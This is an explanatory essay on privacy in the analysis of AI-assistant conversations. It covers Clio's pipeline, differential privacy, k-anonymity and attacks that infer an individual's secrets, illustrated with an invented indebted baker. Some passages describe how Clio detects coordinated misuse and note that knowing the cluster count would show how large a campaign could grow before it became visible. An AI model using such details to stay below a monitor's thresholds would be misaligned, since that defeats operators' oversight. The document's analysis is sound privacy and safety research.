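# Aggregate patterns and individual secrets in the analysis of AI conversations

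## What conversation analytics is, and the two kinds of knowledge in it

Conversation analytics is the automated analysis of many user conversations with an AI assistant to learn how people use it. The operator (the company that runs the assistant and holds the conversations) takes a sample of them. A language model then summarizes what each user wanted, and software groups similar requests. Analysts study the groups, usually without opening the conversations. The best-documented system belongs to Anthropic, the company behind the assistant Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described the system under that name, which Anthropic (2026) has since changed to Anthropic Insights. OpenAI runs automated classifiers over ChatGPT conversations for similar purposes.

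A conversation analytics system takes text that particular people typed, sometimes about their debts or illnesses, and produces descriptions of large groups of users. The privacy question is whether anyone can use the published descriptions to learn about one person's affairs.

### Why operators analyse conversations

Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons for an operator not to pay people to read the chats: users share sensitive personal and business information, the reading is repetitive and can be distressing, and no human team could get through millions of messages a day. A model is cheap by comparison. They estimate that running Clio over 100,000 conversations costs $48.81.

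Much of the work is research into what people use the product for. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues classified a representative sample of chats and traced the product's growth to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers did not read users' messages, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. Economists use the same kind of data to track how use varies by hour, day of the week and time of year. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Requests for sleep advice peaked at around 5 a.m., and the share of personal use rose from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

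Some studies follow individual users but publish only group results. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) ran classifiers over every conversation from a set of heavy voice-mode users and over a random sample from a control group. It also compared the heavy users' survey answers with their usage. Anthropic also linked the survey answers of about 9,700 people to up to 20 of each person's sessions.

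Conversation analytics is also used to detect misuse. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, and the coordination was visible only across the group. Anthropic investigated the accounts and removed them. An economist who wants to know when tax questions peak doesn't need to know who asked them, but a safety team that has found a spam network needs to identify the accounts. For safety work, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check that it applies to its research runs, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts.

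### What a reader of the results sees

The output consists of clusters, which are groups of conversations whose requests are similar in meaning. For each cluster, a reader sees a title, a short model-written description, and usually its share of all conversations. Tamkin and colleagues published a cluster titled "Roleplay as Dungeon Master for tabletop RPG adventures", with a description of how users had the model guide players through adventures and manage the game's rules. Singulariki's *What people actually ask AI to do*, a web page that displays Anthropic's public data, lists 24 broad themes and 618 specific requests. They include "Create, revise, format, and optimize resumes and CVs" (0.34% of conversations) and "Provide financial guidance and investment assistance across multiple domains" (4.31%).

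Some of the published data also break usage down by place. In the public files that accompany *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* by Handa, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2025), the row for Andorra covers 74 sampled conversations from one week of February 2026, of which 42 were for work and 31 were personal. Clio did not support analysis by geography in 2024.

Each of these findings is an **aggregate pattern**, a statement about a group of conversations, such as a topic and its share of use. An aggregate pattern can be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions sometimes assume the worst, so that ordinary legal guidance may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice", and that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Anyone who applies a cluster's label to a particular user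 may be repeating a model's exaggeration.

An **individual secret** is a non-public fact about one identifiable person that cannot be inferred from general knowledge. This excludes a bankruptcy reported in the local newspaper, which is public even if it embarrasses the person, and a debt that cannot be linked to anyone. It also excludes the fact that a particular baker gets up early, which a stranger could guess from knowing that bakers usually do.

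Anthropic makes a similar distinction. It does not consider learning that some Claude users are looking for jobs a privacy harm, because that is true of millions of people and nobody can show that a given individual is among them. It makes an exception for groups so narrow that membership itself identifies people, such as one recognisable local congregation. Tamkin and colleagues went further and defined private information to include anything that could identify a small group or a specific organisation, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

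### One conversation, taken apart

In an invented conversation, a 47-year-old who owns a bakery in a small town asks the assistant how to file for bankruptcy without a business partner finding out, and says the debt is $312,400.

The request itself is common. Many people ask assistants legal and financial questions, and financial guidance is one of the larger themes in Anthropic's public data. A great many small-business owners could have typed the same question, so without the other details it does not identify any of them.

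The age, the trade, the small town and the existence of a partner are another matter. None of them is a secret, since the neighbours know them all, but they narrow down who is speaking. Suppose the town has 4,000 inhabitants and two bakeries. Someone who knows the town and reads "bakery owner" is down to a handful of people, and the age may settle which. Tamkin and colleagues built a five-point scale for this sort of narrowing, on which 5 means that a text identifies nobody and 1 that it singles out an individual or a small group:

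| Score | How far the text narrows the field | Example that Tamkin and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not at all | A question about lists and sets in the programming language Python |
| 4 | Only with a lot of further context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
| 3 | To several thousand people | An email inviting family to Springfield, Ohio |
| 2 | To a specific organisation or community | A jingle for a start-up, with the start-up's name |
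| 1 | To an individual or a small group | A request for help with a résumé, with identifying details |

The bankruptcy question on its own would get a 5. Adding "a bakery in a small town" probably makes it a 4, much like the coffee shop. The town's name could lower it to 3 or below, depending on how many people live there, and the bakery's name would lower it to 2 or 1.

The sum of $312,400 does almost nothing to narrow down who the owner is, yet it is hard to guess. An accountant who knew the trade might estimate a range, but the exact figure has to come from the conversation, the owner or the books. The owner's wish to keep the partner from knowing is also secret, but it is either true or false, so a cynical stranger has a fair chance of guessing it. An observer who states the exact sum therefore gives stronger evidence of a leak than one who says the owner is hiding something.

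The bankruptcy plan is part of an aggregate pattern when considered as a topic that thousands of users raise, but it becomes an individual secret once someone ties it to this owner.

### Naming a person and learning a fact

Privacy can fail in two ways that are easy to confuse. **Identity disclosure** means linking a real person to a record, here by showing that they had a certain conversation or used the assistant at all. **Attribute disclosure** means learning a non-public fact about an identifiable person, whether or not anyone finds the record it came from. Anthropic treats both as harms in its threat model, which describes the attacks its published data should withstand. Its example of identity disclosure, which it calls identity linkage, is revealing that a named person used Claude to discuss their bankruptcy. Its example of attribute disclosure is an observer inferring that someone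 has a serious medical condition that the data never state directly.

Either can happen without the other. Proving that the baker had used Claude to translate a menu would be identity disclosure, but it would reveal almost nothing. If a published cluster consisted entirely of bakery owners in one small town who wanted help with bankruptcy, a neighbour who knew that a particular owner was in it would learn of the insolvency without matching any conversation to a person. With a topic as sensitive as bankruptcy, the two usually happen together, because the cluster's title states the damaging fact and placing the owner in the cluster is enough to reveal it.

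In Anthropic's threat model, an attack can count as successful even if it only narrows the possibilities to a short list of real people. How short the list must be depends on the subject. Narrowing a cluster to twenty possible people matters far less if the cluster is about swimming than if it is about ending a romantic relationship.

How far an observer can narrow things down depends on **side information**, meaning what they already know about the target from other sources. Anthropic assumes an attacker who can use anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain, including the web, news archives, social media, public records, other published chat data and the attacker's own conversations with Claude. That assumption is generous for a stranger, but it leaves out what people know privately about each other, which is a serious gap in the bakery case. The partner knows the owner's age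 and habits, has probably seen some of the accounts, and is the person the owner most wants to keep the plan from.

### Who might want the secret, and what each can see

A member of the public has the published reports and data files, which give titles, descriptions, shares and, in some cases, a breakdown by country or US state. The neighbour, the supplier who is owed money and the partner all have this material, but they differ in how much side information they bring to it.

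In a 2026 pilot, three outside groups each studied roughly 250,000 conversations through Anthropic's system: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. They wrote the questions that the model answered about every conversation, and received categories and percentages rather than the conversations themselves. Anthropic then published the exact outputs, so the researchers' advantage over the public was their say in the questions, not access to more results. A question about the size of the user's debts would be more likely to expose the baker's secret than "What task is the user working on?", which is one reason why Anthropic's legal and privacy staff review each study before it runs and other staff check every cluster before a partner receives it.

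Tamkin and colleagues describe an interface in which an analyst can move across a map of clusters, open broad themes to find narrower ones, split a cluster by language or conversation length, and track its size over time. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes the tool as giving employees no access to raw conversations. This is true for ordinary analysts, but staff with an authorised need, such as the trust and safety team, can open example conversations from a cluster.

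The operator itself holds the logs. For as long as it keeps the conversation, it has the $312,400 figure in plain text and doesn't need to infer it, so the baker's protection at this point comes from the rules about who may open the records and how long the operator keeps them.

Whether someone can recover the secret from the pattern, and how much effort or money that takes, depends on which of these observers is trying and which route they use. The partner might read that small businesses often ask about insolvency, think of the bakery's late payments, and infer the rest. This takes little effort, but the inference may be wrong. If a detail gets through the pipeline into a published description, a patient reader could extract it, though finding it may take money and effort. Someone could also look up the conversation itself, which requires only access, whether through permission or a break-in.

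## What a pattern says about one person

The partner infers the baker's plan by combining a published pattern about many people with some late payments. Privacy researchers disagree about whether this inference violates the baker's privacy. The computer scientists who developed differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change a published result, say it does not, while some philosophers and legal scholars say it can. The answer affects what counts as a successful attack on a conversation analytics system, because almost any useful pattern helps somebody make a better guess about somebody else.

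### The smoker who stayed out of the study

The standard example comes from *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011). A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer raises the premiums of Mary, a smoker. Her premiums would have risen just as much if she had never taken part in the study, because the finding rests on the records of many other patients. The finding may also help her if it persuades her to join a programme for giving up smoking. Dwork concludes that a privacy guarantee should allow such findings and cover only the harm that comes from Mary's own participation.

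We can therefore test any published result by asking whether it would have been much the same without this person's record. If the baker's conversation were deleted from a sample of 250,000, the finding that small-business owners often ask about insolvency would still stand. A cluster description that mentioned a bakery owner with debts of $312,400 would almost certainly disappear, because no other conversation contains that figure. Since the clusters vary from run to run anyway, we have to compare the probability of a given output with the record included and with it removed. Differential privacy limits the ratio of those two probabilities.

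The test deletes one conversation at a time, so it can miss a secret that appears in more than one. If the baker's accountant had also asked the assistant about the $312,400 debt, deleting either conversation would leave the figure in the other. The output could then reveal the debt and still pass the test for each conversation, because the leak would show only if both were deleted.

A test that may seem more natural counts a loss of privacy whenever reading the output changes what an observer believes. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which deals with the 2020 US census, objects that this test treats everything anyone learns from a release as a violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer.

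A theorem supports the objection. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not learn without it. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) proved that no useful database can meet a natural formal version of this goal, because people may have side information. Suppose a neighbour has heard that the baker owes exactly twice the average for bakeries in the region. If someone then publishes the average, $156,200, the neighbour can calculate the baker's exact debt, even if the baker never used the assistant. An operator could rule out every such case only by publishing nothing that anyone could learn from.

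The same question came up in a public dispute over the 2020 census. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues examined the US Census Bureau's new system, which used differential privacy. They predicted the race of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from surnames and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the protected data as with the 2010 data, so they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone. Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the system had worked as intended, and that calling such predictions a violation would "define science to be a privacy attack". The predictor combines the ethnic makeup of each census block with how common each surname is in each ethnic group. People who move across the country may get a different prediction even though their ethnicity has not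 changed, so the prediction describes a relationship between names, places and ethnicity.

Their argument also applies to the baker. If the baker sold the bakery and took a salaried job, they would leave the group that often asks about insolvency. An observer relying on the pattern would then lower their estimate, even though the $312,400 would still be owed.

### How far the pattern gets with the baker

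Suppose that 0.5% of all users ask about bankruptcy in a given year, but 2% of users who own a business do. A neighbour who knew only the general rate would put the chance that the baker had asked at 1 in 200. Knowing the rate for business owners would raise that estimate to 1 in 50, four times as high, but a neighbour who concluded that the baker had asked would still be wrong 98 times in 100.

The partner can make a better guess by combining the pattern with side information. Suppose owners who ask about bankruptcy are ten times as likely as other owners to be paying their suppliers late, and the partner has noticed late payments. An estimate of 1 in 200 would then rise to about 5%, and an estimate of 1 in 50 to about 17%. At 17%, the partner has grounds for suspicion, but the suspicion would still be wrong about five times in six. Most of the rise from 1 in 200 to 17% comes from the late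 payments, which the partner could see without the pattern.

Published data usually gives a cluster's share of all conversations, not the share of business owners who raise the topic. To work out the second figure from the first, a reader would need to know how many business owners use the assistant and how often each of them writes. The neighbour may not know whether the baker uses it. Some people who ask about bankruptcy are students or are asking on behalf of a relative.

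The amount of the debt is much harder to infer than the plan. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A debt below $1 million, stated to the nearest $100, has 10,000 possible values. If all were equally likely, identifying the right one would take log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3, bits. Knowing that business owners often ask about bankruptcy barely narrows the possibilities.

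A more detailed pattern would help a reader a little. If a cluster description added that the owners typically owed between $100,000 and $500,000, a reader who took that range as certain would have 4,000 possible values left, or about 12 bits of uncertainty, which is 1.3 bits less than before. An accountant who knew the trade and estimated $250,000 to $350,000 would be down to 1,000 values, or about 10 bits, without reading the description. One leaked sentence containing the figure would remove all 13.3 bits.

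Whether the owner wants to hide the plan from the partner is a yes-or-no fact that holds at most one bit, so it is much easier to guess from a pattern. If nine in ten people who ask about bankruptcy and have a business partner want to hide it from the partner, anyone who already knows about the owner's plan can guess that the owner wants to hide it too, and will usually be right.

### The limit on average leakage

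A published output can contain only a limited amount of information about the conversations behind it. Let X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ be the n conversations and Y be everything the operator publishes. The entropy H(Y), which is the output's information content in bits, cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the output. The mutual information I(Xᵢ; Y) is the average number of bits by which reading Y reduces a reader's uncertainty about conversation i.

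Take first a reader who wants to learn about all the conversations together. Reading Y cannot remove more uncertainty than Y has information, so I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y) is at most H(Y). That total splits into a sum, one term per conversation: what Y gives about X₁, plus what Y gives about X₂ to someone who already has X₁, plus what Y gives about X₃ to someone who has both, and so on. If the conversations are independent, having X₁ reveals nothing about X₂ on its own. It can only help the reader to interpret Y. Each term is therefore at least as large as what a reader without the earlier conversations would get, and so

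I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) + … + I(Xₙ; Y) ≤ I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y) ≤ H(Y).

Suppose an operator publishes 1,000 cluster summaries with 400 bits of information each, or about 400 letters of English at the common estimate of one bit per letter. Together they hold at most 400,000 bits. If they cover 250,000 conversations, that is an average of at most 1.6 bits per conversation, far short of the 13.3 needed to specify the baker's debt. Most of those bits will describe common topics anyway.

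A low average does not guarantee any particular person's privacy. By the same estimate, a conversation of 2,000 letters holds about 2,000 bits, so 400,000 bits could spell out 200 conversations in full and contain nothing about the other 249,800. The average would still be 1.6 bits per conversation. A single summary could easily include "bakery owner", the name of the town and "$312,400". If it did, the low average would not reduce the harm to the baker.

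Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, make a similar complaint about how researchers score attacks. An attacker's average accuracy across a data set hides the cases that matter most, in which the attacker can confidently pick out a few people with a rare and sensitive trait.

The derivation also assumes that the conversations are independent, and often they are not. If 300 employees of one firm ask about the same unannounced closure, a single sentence about the closure reveals something about all 300, and the information about each employee adds up to far more than the sentence contains. General patterns also link conversations, but more weakly. An observer who does not know how common bankruptcy questions are will revise their estimate for every user on learning the rate. The limit therefore applies most cleanly to a reader who already knows the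 population's habits, and it caps what that reader can learn about individuals beyond those habits.

Side information can also get around the limit. A published total of 20 debts is one short number, and a stranger could learn little from it about any one debtor. But someone who already knew 19 of the debts could subtract them from the total to find the last one exactly, whichever debt it was.

### Whether an attack beats a guess

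An attacker could correctly guess that the baker is in financial trouble without learning it from the pipeline. Showing that something leaked requires comparing the attacker's guess with the **baseline guess**, the best guess at the secret that someone could make from side information and general knowledge without the pipeline's output.

Even very high accuracy means little without a baseline. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* describes an attacker who correctly guesses the sickle cell status of 99.999% of the people in a database, which most people would accept as a privacy failure. If one person in 3,000 had the disease, an attacker who answered "no" for everybody would score 99.97% without identifying a single patient. The attack in the survey beats that score by about 0.03 percentage points.

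Jayaraman and Evans checked whether published attribute inference attacks meet this standard. In these attacks, the attacker has part of a person's record and access to a machine-learning model trained on such records, and tries to work out a missing sensitive value. Statisticians have long filled gaps in survey data by imputation, which predicts the missing value from the known ones using patterns in other people's records. An attacker who uses imputation doesn't need access to the model.

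Several earlier attacks did worse than imputation, and some did worse than always guessing the most common value. On the US census data that Jayaraman and Evans used, always guessing the most common race was right 78% of the time, and imputation was right 82% of the time. One published attack was right 65% of the time and another 6%.

For a harder task, they trained a small neural network on 50,000 Texas hospital records and had each attacker pick, from 10,000 patients in the training data, the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. Random picks would be right about 28% of the time, because that was the share of patients who were Hispanic. The attackers had between 50 and 5,000 complete records of other patients to learn from. A black-box attacker could only send queries to the network and read its answers, while a white-box attacker could also inspect the activity of its individual neurons.

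| Share of the 100 picks that were right | With 5,000 other records | With 500 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the network | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box attack combined with imputation | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box attack combined with imputation | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Looking inside the network helped an attacker with only 50 records a great deal, because the network had learned statistical patterns that such a small sample could not show. An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing from the network.

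Jayaraman and Evans also ran what amounts to the counterfactual test. On average, the white-box attack exposed about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation had missed. When the researchers deleted those patients' records and retrained the network, about 23 of the 39 remained exposed. Deletion therefore didn't protect most of them, because the attack drew on what the network had learned from everybody else.

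These experiments used tables of data and small networks, so the percentages do not carry over to written cluster summaries, but prior knowledge probably plays the same role there. Outsiders have little data of their own about what people ask an AI assistant, so they are closer to the attacker with 50 records than to the one with 5,000. Published clusters can therefore improve an outsider's guesses about people who never used the assistant.

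A fair test of a conversation analytics system would separate this effect from a leak by comparing three attackers with the same side information about the same targets. The first sees no published output, the second sees output produced after the operator removed the target's conversation, and the third sees output that includes it. Suppose the first attacker names the right secret for 2% of targets and the second for 8%. The difference is due to what the attacker learns from the pattern about people like the target. If the third attacker succeeds for 60%, the pipeline has leaked secrets from the targets' conversations. If the third also succeeds for 8%, the attacker has learned about bakers in general.

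The baseline attacker should also have the best tools available. A capable language model can guess a lot about a person from their job, age and town. If a researcher gives the model only to the attacker who sees the output, the researcher will mistake the model's general knowledge for a leak.

### The case that inference itself can wrong people

None of this would comfort a baker whose bank had refused a loan because of a pattern. Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, argues that an organisation violates a person's privacy when it uses many other people's data to predict sensitive information about them, against their will or without their knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. One of Mühlhoff's examples is the American retailers that used purchases to predict which customers were pregnant and send them advertisements. The retailers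 could predict that a woman was pregnant even if she had told nobody, because other customers who later bought baby products had revealed which earlier purchases went with pregnancy.

Mühlhoff objects mainly to a step called the prediction gap. Statistics about a population yield a probability, such as a 2% chance that a business owner is considering bankruptcy. A lender has to say yes or no, so it bets on one outcome and treats the applicant as if that outcome were already a fact. Mühlhoff argues that this can wrong the applicant even if the prediction is inaccurate. In the bakery figures, 98 of 100 predictions are wrong. To a privacy engineer, those errors show that the pattern has exposed nobody, but if a lender acted on the pattern, 98 owners would lose a loan over a plan they never had.

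In a second article, *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2023) compares prediction with two older threats, intrusion into confidential records and the re-identification of anonymous ones. Prediction requires neither, because a model can be trained on anonymous data. Its owner can then apply it to millions of people at almost no extra cost. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data but largely excludes anonymised data, so the people affected by the predictions have few rights over the data used to produce them. Users who agree to share their own data are in effect also deciding for others. Mühlhoff widens the definition in the 2023 article to cover predictions that could result in unequal treatment, even if they have not yet done so, and calls for public control over companies' "prediction power".

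From this standpoint, differential privacy can look like part of the problem. Mühlhoff, in *How machine learning methods that claim to protect privacy fuel discrimination*, calls it and predictive privacy "antagonists" and suspects that industry promotes it to keep discriminatory business models viable. His suspicion about motive is hard to test, but his technical complaint has support. When Jayaraman and Evans trained their networks with differential privacy, the white-box attack worked about as well as before. This result fits the view of Bun and colleagues that a good privacy system should leave population patterns intact.

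*Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) moves the concern from the person to the group. Analysts of very large data sets look for types of people, and the individual is often incidental to them. The groups need not exist beforehand, because the analyst's choice of property determines who belongs. The same bus holds one group for someone counting children and another for someone counting pensioners. Taylor and colleagues ask whether such a group can have a privacy of its own ("its" privacy) beyond the separate interests of its members ("their" privacy). They argue that someone can infringe a group's privacy even if its members never find out that they were profiled.

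Nobody belongs to a cluster such as "small-business owners asking how to hide a bankruptcy from a partner" until software groups similar requests and a model writes the title. If the title exaggerates, as Anthropic warns that cluster descriptions sometimes do, it could unfairly hurt every small-business owner who applies for credit.

It is harder to say what rights should follow. An algorithm groups people who do not know one another, so they cannot agree on what they want or appoint anyone to ask for it. An absolute right against inference would also have let smokers block the research on smoking and cancer. Mühlhoff accepts that an absolute right is unworkable and that predictive privacy must give way to some beneficial uses.

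The two camps agree that the baker's own record plays no part in the inference, but disagree about whether "privacy" is the right name for the harm. In practice, this matters mostly for the choice of remedy. Opting out or deleting a conversation protects the baker against a leak, but not against a lender that relies on everyone else's conversations. Protection against the lender requires rules about which predictions lenders may act on, and operators who consider how people could use a pattern before publishing it. Even so, the lender has only made a guess about the baker and has not learned the secret, the $312,400.

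### When a pattern comes close to disclosure

The distinction between inference and disclosure is hard to maintain when nearly everyone in a recognisable group shares the fact. If a published table showed that 19 of the 20 bakery owners in a named district had asked about bankruptcy, a neighbour who knew that the baker was one of the 20 would be 95% sure that the baker had asked. Without the baker's conversation, the table would show 18 of 19, or 94.7%, so it passes the counterfactual test almost perfectly. By any ordinary standard, publishing it would still disclose the baker's private business to the neighbour.

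Inference can be this accurate on real data. In Jayaraman and Evans's census experiment, about 6% of people were Asian. An attacker who used imputation alone, with 5,000 records of other people and no access to the network, picked the 100 most likely candidates and was right about 91 of them. The known attributes included each person's native country, which probably explains much of the accuracy. Although race is often visible, the same method would work for a hidden trait that correlated as strongly with a visible one. Mühlhoff gives the example of a model that predicts a rare and incurable genetic disease from easily available data. Anyone with the model and the data could learn of the illness, perhaps before the patient did.

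Knowing something about a group with high certainty harms a particular person only if an observer can tell who is in the group. If everyone in a cluster is insolvent but the only sign of membership is a conversation that outsiders cannot see, the cluster exposes no one. People are at risk when the description adds traits that their neighbours can check, such as a trade and a town, which is why Anthropic makes an exception for very narrow groups.

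Even in the district with 20 bakeries, the neighbour would not normally learn how much the baker owes. Nineteen owners who have all asked about bankruptcy can each owe a different amount, so a reader could find the baker's debt only if the published output included the figure from a conversation.

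## How summarising and clustering strip out individual detail, and what gets through

For the $312,400 to appear in a published description, it has to get through every stage of the pipeline. Clio is the easiest system to follow, because Tamkin and colleagues published its prompts and named its models. In 2026 Anthropic described the current prompts as substantially the same. A run starts from a random sample, so many conversations never enter it. Those that do go through five stages:

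| Stage | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facet extraction | One conversation | A small model answers a question about it | A facet of at most two sentences |
| Clustering | All the facets | Software converts each facet to numbers and groups similar ones | Groups of facets |
| Size check | The groups | Software drops groups with too few accounts or conversations | The larger groups |
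| Cluster summary | A sample of facets from one group | A larger model describes what they have in common | A title and a two-sentence description |
| Audit | The title and description | A model rates them for identifying details | The clusters that pass |

### From a conversation to a facet

A facet is one attribute of a single conversation. Software can compute some facets directly, such as the number of messages. For others, a model reads the transcript and answers a question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" In 2024 Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, because this step runs once for every conversation. Anthropic prompted the model to leave out all proper nouns, as well as names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses "and so on".

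Much of the individual detail disappears here because a facet is short. In their cost estimate, Tamkin and colleagues assume an average conversation of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and a facet of 100.

In the baker's facet, the model might write that the user wants to know how the owner of a small-town bakery can file for bankruptcy without a business partner finding out. Under the rule on locations, it should leave out the town's name. It will probably leave out the age and the debt too, since the request makes sense without them. But the instructions do not mention ages or sums of money, so the model could write "a 47-year-old bakery owner with $312,400 in debt" without clearly breaking a rule. The prompt also includes instructions to give descriptive answers and to be specific about potentially harmful conversations, since safety teams need that specificity.

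The model doesn't always follow the rules either. Tamkin and colleagues print six conversations from WildChat, a public data set that researchers collected by offering free access to chatbots, along with their summaries. Three of the six summaries contain a proper noun despite the ban: "Minecraft", "Jailbreak" (a game) and "England". These words don't identify anyone, but the same error could let through a name that does, such as the name of a bakery.

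A facet can also be wrong, because the model may invent something, miss sarcasm or misread slang. When reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate, and 93% of those in the half that came from a random sample. The main error was leaving out some requests in long conversations on several topics. If the baker had spent an hour on sourdough recipes before asking about bankruptcy, the facet might cover only the recipes. That mistake would protect the baker's privacy and make the count of bankruptcy questions slightly too low.

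The later stages work from the facets and never go back to the conversation. Let X be the conversation, F all the facets that the pipeline extracts from it, and Y the published output. Because X affects Y only through F, a result called the data processing inequality applies:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; F).

The output cannot reveal more about the conversation than the facets do. If the debt is missing from every facet, a cluster description could contain the right figure only by coincidence, even if a later step fails.

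### Grouping facets by meaning

Next, an embedding model converts each facet into a list of 768 numbers. We can treat the list as a position in space, with sentences of similar meaning close together. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the facets into k clusters. It starts with k centre points, assigns each facet to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its facets, and repeats until the groups settle. In doing so, it tries to minimise

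Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²,

where eᵢ is the position of facet i and μ_c(i) is the centre of its cluster. In other words, it looks for groups whose members are as close as possible to their group's average.

Analysts set k according to the sample size, and k can run to many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues do not publish the values they use. Anyone who knew them could work out how large a coordinated campaign could grow before it formed its own cluster.

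Clustering does not remove anything from a facet. If the baker's facet mentioned the debt before clustering, it still does afterwards, but it is now grouped with insolvency questions from restaurant owners and freelancers. The number of clusters, k, determines how similar the facets in each group are. With a small k, the baker's facet might join a broad group about business finance. With a very large k and enough similar conversations, bakers in financial trouble could have their own cluster.

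The clustering assigns every facet to a cluster, even when none fits well. Reviewers checked 5,904 assignments across 183 clusters and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Some of these mistakes were subtle, such as putting a question about analysing a stock in a cluster about business case studies.

### The size threshold and k-anonymity

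Clio drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few accounts. Counting conversations alone would not be enough, because one person could produce 30 of them in a month. Tamkin and colleagues do not publish either minimum.

The rule resembles **k-anonymity**, which the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney set out in 2002 for tables of personal records. (The k here is a minimum group size and is unrelated to the k in k-means.) A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least k records. Quasi-identifiers are attributes such as age, trade and postcode that do not name a person but that an observer could match with another source.

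Suppose a table of debtors contains a 47-year-old bakery owner in a named town. If no other row has the same age, business and town, a neighbour who knows these details can find the baker's row. The publisher could replace them with "aged 40 to 49", "food business" and the name of the county. If every row then shared its three values with at least nine others, the table would be 10-anonymous, and the neighbour could not use those values to narrow the search to fewer than ten rows.

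That would hide which row was the baker's, but it might not protect the secret. If all ten people had filed for bankruptcy, the neighbour would learn that the baker had too. The definition also doesn't restrict the debt column. If the partner had already seen half the accounts and knew that the total was a little over $300,000, they could identify the baker's row by the only figure in that range.

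Clio's size rule is weaker than k-anonymity, because members of a cluster are similar but not identical. A cluster might contain 99 facets about small-business insolvency that mention no trade and one about a bakery with debts of $312,400. The software counts 100 conversations from 100 accounts and keeps the cluster, without checking whether one facet contains something the other 99 lack. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees such as k-anonymity and differential privacy are hard to apply to rich written descriptions, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection and on tests of the result. A later system, Urania, adds differential privacy to this kind of pipeline.

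Under the size rule, a topic appears in the results only if a minimum number of accounts contributed to its cluster. A topic that only one person raised cannot have its own cluster, although the conversation may still end up in a broader one. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so a published cluster can combine distinct activities.

The same rule makes Clio a poor tool for finding rare behaviour. If only one person asks for help with something extremely dangerous, Clio hides that person just as it hides the baker. Tamkin and colleagues describe both this and the loss of some clusters about public figures and organisations as fundamental limitations of the design. Clio also cannot show that a behaviour is absent, because imperfect clustering or deliberate evasion could hide it.

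### Describing what the group has in common

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, then writes the text that analysts see. It receives 50 facets drawn at random from the cluster and, for contrast, the 50 nearest facets from outside it. It writes a two-sentence description and a title of at most ten words. According to the prompt, the title should reflect most of the facets, not just one or two.

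The random draw protects the baker to some extent. If the cluster contains m facets, and m is more than 50, the chance that the draw includes the baker's facet is 50/m, which is 50% for a cluster of 100 and 5% for a cluster of 1,000. Even if the draw includes it, the model also gets 49 others. The title would probably be something like "Explain bankruptcy options for small businesses". It would leave out the debt, the trade and the partner, because few of the other facets mention them.

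Tamkin and colleagues say that they also tell the model to leave out private information at this stage. In the prompt in their appendix, they don't explicitly tell it to do this, and they ask it to be as descriptive as possible. The baker is therefore probably protected here mainly because unusual details are unrepresentative.

That protection fails for details that many conversations share. In 2026, privacy researchers at Imperial College London examined the clusters from Anthropic's pilot with outside research groups. One description contained distinctive wording from a popular open-source software project, and the researchers identified the project with high confidence. Many unrelated people had used the tool, so its wording was typical of the cluster, and a rule against unrepresentative details would not have removed it. The researchers could not connect the project to any identifiable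 user.

In principle, the same thing could happen to a firm whose employees all pasted a confidential template into their personal accounts. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that a private tool would surface this way, because many unrelated users would have to be using it. It still plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially and to change how the model writes descriptions so that they copy distinctive wording less often.

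Clio then groups the clusters into broader themes. At these levels, the model works only from the titles and descriptions of the clusters below. In the cost estimate, 1,000 clusters become 100 and then 10. At the top level, the baker's question might be one of many thousands under a heading such as "Provide financial and legal guidance".

### What the auditor looks for

The auditor is another prompted model. It rates each title and description on the five-point scale, from 1 (identifies an individual or small group) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2.

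The scale measures how easily a text identifies someone, not how sensitive it is. One example in the auditor's prompt describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and it scores 5 because nothing in it points to a particular person. A description of "small-town bakery owners who want to hide a bankruptcy from a business partner" would probably score 4 and pass. But the auditor has only the description to go on, so its score can't reflect the risk that a partner who has been counting the unpaid invoices might recognise the owner.

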